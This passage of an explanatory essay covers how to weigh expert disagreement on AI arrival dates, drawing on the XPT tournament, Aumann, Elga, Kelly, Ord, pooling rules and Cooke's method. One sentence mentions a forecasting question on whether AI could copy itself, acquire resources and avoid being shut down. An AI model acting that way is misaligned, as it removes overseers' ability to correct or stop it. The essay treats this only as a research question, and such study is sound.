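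Without such a test, people would have to wait to see how accurate the systems' live forecasts turn out to be. Ten-year forecasts from the systems that matched skilled humans in 2026 can't be scored until 2036. That is 14 years before the median date that LEAP's experts gave for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, but nine years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers. A proven AI forecaster would therefore give useful warning only if advanced AI is still a long way off. Faster progress would produce better forecasters sooner, but advanced AI would also arrive sooner, leaving less time to check their accuracy.

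## How to weigh experts who disagree

No forecaster, human or AI, has a proven record of predicting when anything like human-level AI will arrive, so anyone who wants a date has to weigh conflicting forecasts. Suppose two people make forecasts in 2026. The early forecaster has a median of 2030 and an 80 percent interval from 2027 to 2050. The late forecaster has a median of 2060 and an 80 percent interval from 2042 to 2100. If both forecasts follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail towards later dates, she gives AI an 82 percent chance of arriving by 2040 and he gives it 7 percent. Philosophers have asked how far each of them should move towards the other, and statisticians have asked what a third person should believe after hearing both.

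### Checking that they disagree

Two experts whose forecasts are thirty years apart may disagree much less once they answer the same question. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, where the term meant a system that could do well on four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a difficult Atari game. After the tournament, the organisers asked about AI that could cheaply replace human labour altogether. The superforecasters gave that only a 13 percent chance by 2070, as Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Two people could cite these figures against each other without noticing that both came from the same group.

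Some of the gap may also be noise. The follow-up survey asked for the chance that AI would be transformative by 2070, which it defined as world output rising more than 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. It also asked for the chance of such growth by 2100 from any cause. The superforecasters' median was 3.8 percent for the first question and 3 percent for the second, while the experts gave 16 percent and 10 percent. These answers are inconsistent, because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If people contradict themselves by this much, a difference of a few percentage points between two of them may mean nothing.

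### The disputes that remain

Sarma and colleagues identify three disputes that remain even when people agree on definitions. The most important is whether current methods are enough to reach advanced AI. People who think so point out that AI models have improved predictably as computing power and data have grown by several orders of magnitude, and they see no reason in principle for this to stop. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models lack a model of the world and can't plan. A stronger version of this view is that current systems also can't invent the methods that would replace them, so people would have to make the breakthrough.

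Models trained with more computing power should provide evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can solve problems unlike those they trained on. Both sides expect such models to score higher on benchmarks, so higher scores alone won't settle the disagreement. Researchers would need a test that distinguishes real generalisation from skilful recombination of familiar examples, and designing one is an unsolved problem.

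A second dispute, about how fast AI will spread through the economy, matters only to forecasters whose target includes deployment or economic effects. Some expect very capable systems to solve their own deployment problems, while others expect regulation, liability and the need to reorganise companies to slow adoption however good the systems are. Users' impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are now old, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is in 2026.

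This dispute may be hard to settle gradually. We would expect rapid adoption without measurable economic growth if AI will take decades to matter, but also if companies are still making the changes that will let them benefit from it.

The third dispute is about how quickly AI will improve once it can do much of the research itself. Some people expect continuous progress over several years, with visible effects along the way. Others think years of progress could happen within months inside an AI company. Still others expect limits on hardware, data or new ideas to keep progress slow even after AI can do all the research. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up is evidence against the slowest version of this last view, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last. Sarma and colleagues add that most of the relevant evidence, such as records of who or what wrote a company's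 code, is private.

You could find out which dispute separates the two forecasters by asking the one with the later date what date he would give if current methods were enough. If he says 2035, most of the gap comes from their disagreement about current methods, and the results of the next large training runs should bring their forecasts closer. If he still says 2055, those results would hardly change his forecast, and you could ask about the other disputes instead.

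### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability, even with different evidence, if three conditions hold. They must have the same prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if they had no evidence. Each must update by Bayes' rule. Their current probabilities must also be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

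For the proof, let M stand for everything that is common knowledge between the two forecasters. She would say 82 percent given any private evidence consistent with M, because otherwise her number wouldn't be common knowledge. If we average over all the evidence she might have, the shared prior must assign AI by 2040 a probability of 82 percent given M. The same reasoning applied to him gives 7 percent. One prior can't assign both probabilities, so at least one of the conditions must be false.

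The forecasters don't need to explain their reasoning. If one says 82 percent and the other says 7 percent, each learns that the other has strong evidence and should revise their own estimate. Later work showed that if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they will eventually agree, provided there are only finitely many possibilities to consider.

AI forecasters read one another's work and still disagree, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail. They may have different priors. One may start from how rarely people achieve very ambitious research goals, and another from decades of steady growth in computing power. They may also doubt each other's reasoning or honesty, in which case they won't treat a surprising forecast as a sign that its author has evidence they lack. The theorem doesn't help determine whose prior is better. Two people who meet all its conditions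 will agree, but possibly on a date that is badly wrong.

### The equal-weight view

Real people rarely meet Aumann's conditions, so philosophers have asked what people should do when they have the same evidence and still disagree. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the equal-weight view, which the philosopher David Christensen also supports. On this view, you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own. Someone is your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it.

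In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never see the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70 percent confident that she is right. After many races, she will be almost certain that she is the better judge, although all she has learned is that they often disagree. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that she should have been only 50 percent confident each time. He thinks the same holds for judgements about complicated evidence.

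An obvious objection is that some answers are too strange to deserve equal weight. Elga discusses Christensen's example of two friends who work out their share of a modest restaurant bill and get $28 and $280. The first friend can reasonably trust her own answer. Elga agrees, because his full rule takes the circumstances into account:

P(I am right) = P(I would be right, given the circumstances of the disagreement)

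The second probability is the one you would give if you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have said that if one answer looked absurd to her, it was probably the wrong one.

The early forecaster might use the same defence because 2060 looks absurd to her, but 2030 may look just as absurd to the late forecaster. Elga accepts that equal weight is appropriate again if each person finds the other's answer absurd and neither has a better record in such cases. If the two forecasters are peers, each should then give AI by 2040 a probability of about 44 percent, halfway between their estimates of 82 and 7 percent.

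If one of the two experts is roughly right, AI will probably arrive well before or well after the midpoint between their medians, so they shouldn't simply split the difference and expect it in 2045. An equal mixture of their forecasts has a median of about 2044, but its 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2086, and it gives only about a 15% chance to the years from 2040 to 2050.

In practice, the forecasters may not be peers in Elga's sense. They probably disagree about related questions too, such as whether current methods are enough, and each may have decided long ago that the other is unreliable. The equal-weight view then lets each favour their own forecast. This makes the view easier to accept but less useful, because their low opinions of each other may rest on the dispute they are trying to settle. Another objection, from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, is that the view is itself controversial,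 so its supporters should give weight to the philosophers who reject it.

### Kelly's reply

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), Kelly argues that the equal-weight view ignores the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same evidence about a claim. One gives it an 80 percent chance and the other gives it 20 percent, which is what the evidence supports. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50 percent. Kelly accepts that the person who read the evidence correctly should probably become somewhat less sure, but he finds it implausible that she should move as far as the person who misread it.

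In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a probability of 30 percent, but one person says 70 and the other says 90. The equal-weight view implies that it is now reasonable for both to believe the average, 80 percent. Kelly doubts that averaging two mistakes can make a belief reasonable. His alternative is the total evidence view, which holds that people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that others have interpreted it differently.

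He also argues that the equal-weight view relies on the strong assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence. If the evidence allows both 70 percent and slightly less, two people could hold those views, know that they disagree, and have no reason to change. Many philosophers reject the assumption, and it seems especially doubtful for AI timelines, where estimates depend so much on the prior.

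If Kelly is right, how much each of the two forecasters should revise their forecast depends on what the evidence about AI supports. That advice is hard for them to follow, since both think they have read the evidence correctly. It is more useful to a third person who can check some of the reasoning. If she finds that the early forecast depends on a spreadsheet error, she should discount it, however good the forecaster's reputation. If she can't judge any of the arguments, the two opinions are nearly all the evidence she has, and Kelly agrees that she should then give peers equal weight.

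### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Toby Ord applies something close to the equal-weight view to AI. In the Forethought essay, he argues that the correct response to lasting expert disagreement is a broad distribution over arrival dates, rather than an early or late date. His first premise is that many intelligent, well-informed people disagree, and that they come from different fields whose evidence no single person can judge well. To justify a narrow range, you would have to think a peer is very unlikely to see more clearly than you do, but Ord says peers do so half the time.

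Ord's second premise is that many of these experts' own forecasts have broad distributions. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for predicting that AI will come soon. When Ord was writing, Kokotajlo's most likely single year for AI that matches top human experts was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord compares this to telling a policymaker that AI could come any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range.

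Ord's distribution for when transformative AI will arrive is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. He also considers it reasonable to combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil into one mixture.

One objection is that deferring to everyone can dilute better evidence. Suppose nine experts give AI by 2030 a 10 percent chance, and a tenth, who has seen data inside an AI company that they consider decisive, gives it 80 percent. The average is 17 percent, which is far too low if the tenth expert is right about the data. Ord's argument is therefore weaker when one side has clearly seen more, as METR's staff had after their study of Anthropic, than when nobody can tell which experts have better evidence.

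Elga has a rule for the opposite case, in which you trust an adviser's judgement but know something that she doesn't. You should believe what she would believe if she had your extra information:

P(H, given that her probabilities are P′) = P′(H, given X)

You may know something relevant that an expert didn't know when she made her forecast. The XPT's superforecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Someone who trusts their judgement today should ask what they would have said if they had known about the next four years, rather than adopt their date of 2060. In 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a median of 2047 for AGI. This is only a partial answer, because they used a different definition and assumed that AGI arrives this century.

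Combining experts' forecasts into a broad distribution can also count the same disagreement twice. If each expert has already widened her forecast because others disagree, a mixture of those forecasts will be wider than the evidence justifies. But making a forecast somewhat too wide is usually a smaller mistake than making a narrow one that turns out to be wrong.

### Three ways to pool probabilities

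Suppose three experts put the probability of advanced AI by 2040 at 60, 20 and 2 percent. Different ways of combining these estimates give considerably different results.

| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | One expert is right, and you can't tell which |
| Median | 20% | Extreme answers are probably mistakes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | Each expert has weighed the evidence, with errors in both directions |

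The mean is exactly right if each of the three experts has a one in three chance of having the correct model. High forecasts still count in the mean, because a 60 percent forecast adds 20 points to it whatever the other two experts say. The median ignores how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are, so it would still be 20 percent if the lowest forecast were 19 percent instead of 2.

To use the geometric mean, you convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). The three experts' odds are 1.5, 0.25 and about 0.02. You multiply these, take the cube root to get 0.197, and divide that by 1.197 to get a probability of 16 percent. Very confident answers can change the result a lot. If the lowest expert said 0.01 percent instead of 2, the result would fall to 3 percent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. This sensitivity is reasonable if the expert has strong evidence for being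 so sure, but dangerous if she is careless with small numbers.

All three results lie between the highest and lowest answers, but the right answer may not. Suppose the experts all started from 20 percent and then found independent evidence. You would then multiply the effects of their evidence instead of averaging them. The first expert's evidence raised the odds sixfold, the second's left them unchanged and the third's cut them by a factor of about 12. Together these roughly halve the odds, which gives 11 percent. AI experts share most of their evidence, so this calculation would usually exaggerate what they know.

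*What Is the "Equal Weight View"? (2009)* discusses how hard it is to turn equal weight into an exact rule for probabilities. One difficulty is that the result can depend on whether you average before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the three experts see evidence that doubles everyone's odds. If they update first and you then average their probabilities, you get 37 percent. If you average first and then double the odds, you get 43 percent. The second figure is right if you think one expert has the correct model, because the evidence also makes it more likely that the expert who said 60 percent is the one who has it. The geometric mean of the odds gives 28 percent in either order.

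### A thousand experts can be worth three

Because experts share many of their errors, a larger survey doesn't necessarily give a better date. If every pair of experts' errors has a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones and a thousand are worth 3.3. No number of such experts can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. Adding one expert whose errors are unrelated to those of the first ten would raise the group's value to 3.7, if you weight her properly, which is more than you would get by adding 990 people who share the original group's assumptions.

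Nobody knows how correlated forecasters' errors about AI timelines are, or can measure this until advanced AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. Two forecasters from different fields who use different data may therefore be more informative than a large survey of people who read the same posts, even if neither is more skilled than the typical respondent.

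### Cooke's method

Experts needn't have equal weight if there is a fair way to measure how good they are. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that measures this with test questions, and others have used it for risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. Each expert answers questions, often about ten, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

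If an expert is calibrated, 5 percent of the true answers should fall below her 5th percentile, 45 percent between that and her median, 45 percent between her median and her 95th percentile, and 5 percent above that. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would by chance miss this pattern by at least as much as she did. A second score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

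Suppose one expert's four ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers. Her calibration score is 0.68. Another expert gives narrower ranges, and his numbers are 3, 3, 2 and 2, so half of the true answers fall outside ranges that should contain 90 percent of them. His score is 0.014. Even if his ranges are twice as informative as hers, her weight in Cooke's system is about 24 times his.

Cooke's method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the question that matters. Few suitable test questions exist for AI timelines, because those with known answers are mostly about benchmarks, revenue or computing power over a year or two. In the XPT, accuracy on questions like these had almost no correlation with people's long-term views. The test questions are also not independent. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed four AI questions for that one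 reason, and Cooke's formula would count them as four separate failures.

The method could still identify a forecaster whose ranges are always too narrow, but it can't show whether to give more weight to someone who knows AI or someone who is good at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for favoring either kind of expertise.

### Incentives and selection

Every group of experts has reasons to be biased, and most have reasons to be biased in either direction.

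| Group | What it knows best | Why its dates may be too early | Why its dates may be too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Unreleased models | Early dates attract money and staff | Early dates may invite regulation |
| Safety researchers | Arguments about dates and risks | People who expect AI soon join the field, and urgency helps with funding | A named year that passes without AI damages their credibility |
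| Academic AI researchers | Methods and their limits | Optimists are more likely to enter the field | Many can't see the best models, and success with large models may devalue their own specialism |
| Superforecasters | Base rates and calibration | Those who choose AI questions may be unusually interested in AI | They know less about AI and are used to expecting little change |

80,000 Hours thinks company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. It acknowledges that they are easy to dismiss, because the industry selects for people who believe in AI and they want to raise money. Their spending doesn't clearly show what they believe. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may invest heavily because it fears being second, without being convinced that advanced AI is close.

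Academic researchers have less reason to sell a product, but their survey answers haven't been very reliable. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. In the 2023 survey, their median estimate was only a 10 percent chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, yet they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. As 80,000 Hours says, someone can publish papers about one kind of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field.

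People with excellent forecasting records can disagree. In January 2023 the forecasting team Samotsvety gave AGI a 63 percent chance by 2050. A few months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given a 21 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The definitions differ, which explains some of the gap. Samotsvety also knew more about AI, which is a reason to trust its forecast more. But 80,000 Hours notes that its members were more likely to have joined because they already thought AI was important, which is a reason to trust it less. Nobody can tell how much each factor affected the forecast.

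Safety researchers have spent more time than most people thinking about when advanced AI will arrive. But many of them know one another, and some chose their careers because they had already accepted the case for early AI. Ord worries that if AI arrives late, people will treat warnings about it as discredited. A researcher with that worry might give a later date in public than in private.

A motive for saying something doesn't make it false. The statement's value as evidence depends on how likely the person would be to say it if it weren't true. If a chief executive would predict advanced AI within three years in any case, the prediction is almost no evidence. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is better evidence. Kokotajlo had become famous for a scenario set in 2027, so his shift in late 2025 to later dates was more informative than another warning about 2027 would have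 been. The same applies when critics who have built a reputation on doubting AI move their dates earlier.

### When opponents argue at length

If people disagreed mostly because they didn't know one another's arguments, a long debate should reduce the disagreement. The XPT tested this over four months in 2022, with superforecasters and experts eventually debating in the same teams. At the end, the two groups still disagreed, with a median date for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent for the median AI expert. Hadshar reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

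During the tournament, the superforecasters came to agree more with one another about when advanced AI would arrive, while the AI experts came to agree less. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates fell by 38 percent, and that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35 percent. On the question about Bostrom, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42 percent and the AI experts' roughly tripled. Only five to nine AI experts answered these questions, so one or two people changing their minds could explain the increases.

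The superforecasters may have converged without learning more about AI. The organisers could not yet score questions about 2050 or 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what skilled forecasters will say. Participants who are good at this should converge as they learn one another's views, whether or not those views are right.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more focused debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of this by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change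 their minds the most.

Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The institute found that different long-run expectations and general outlooks explained the dispute better than misunderstanding did.

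The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would have severe negative effects, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. These forecasts covered a broader set of harms as well as a longer period, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the groups disagreed partly about when powerful AI would transform the world, not just about whether it could be dangerous.

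Events seem to have changed more minds than debate did. In 2026, the median dates for AGI from LEAP's superforecasters and experts were only three years apart. In 2022, a gap of 14 years remained after four months of debate. The comparison is imperfect because the LEAP panel had different members and answered different questions. Still, experts probably won't settle the date soon by debating one another.

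### A procedure for readers

Someone who needs a date and can't investigate every argument could do the following.

1. Choose one definition and one deadline that matter to your decision, such as AI that can do all remote work by 2040. Leave out forecasts of other things unless you can convert them.
2. Collect probabilities instead of single years. If an expert gives only a median, treat the rest of her distribution as unknown, and assume that it is wide.
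3. Check when each expert last updated. For an old forecast, estimate what the same person would say after seeing the evidence since then.
4. Put experts who rely on the same data or belong to the same circle into one group. Combine their answers before comparing them with other groups, so that the largest group doesn't win by its size.
5. Decide how much weight each group deserves before you look at its answer. Consider its access to evidence, its record on similar questions and whether it would say the same thing if AI were far away. If you have no good reason to prefer one group, use equal weights.
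6. Read the main argument on each side and look for errors that you can check yourself. Change the weights if you find one, but not because a conclusion feels wrong.
7. Pool the answers with both the mean and the geometric mean of odds. If the results differ a lot, use the whole range.
8. Write down which result would change your mind, by how much and when you expect to see it.

Weighting the two forecasters equally gives a 44 percent chance of AI by 2040 using the mean and 37 percent using the geometric mean of odds. If you had decided in advance that the early forecaster was twice as likely to be right, because she had seen unreleased models, the mean would be 57 percent. A reasonable reader could therefore end up anywhere from the high thirties to the high fifties. If a plan makes sense at 40 percent but not at 55, you can't decide whether to adopt it from the experts' forecasts alone.
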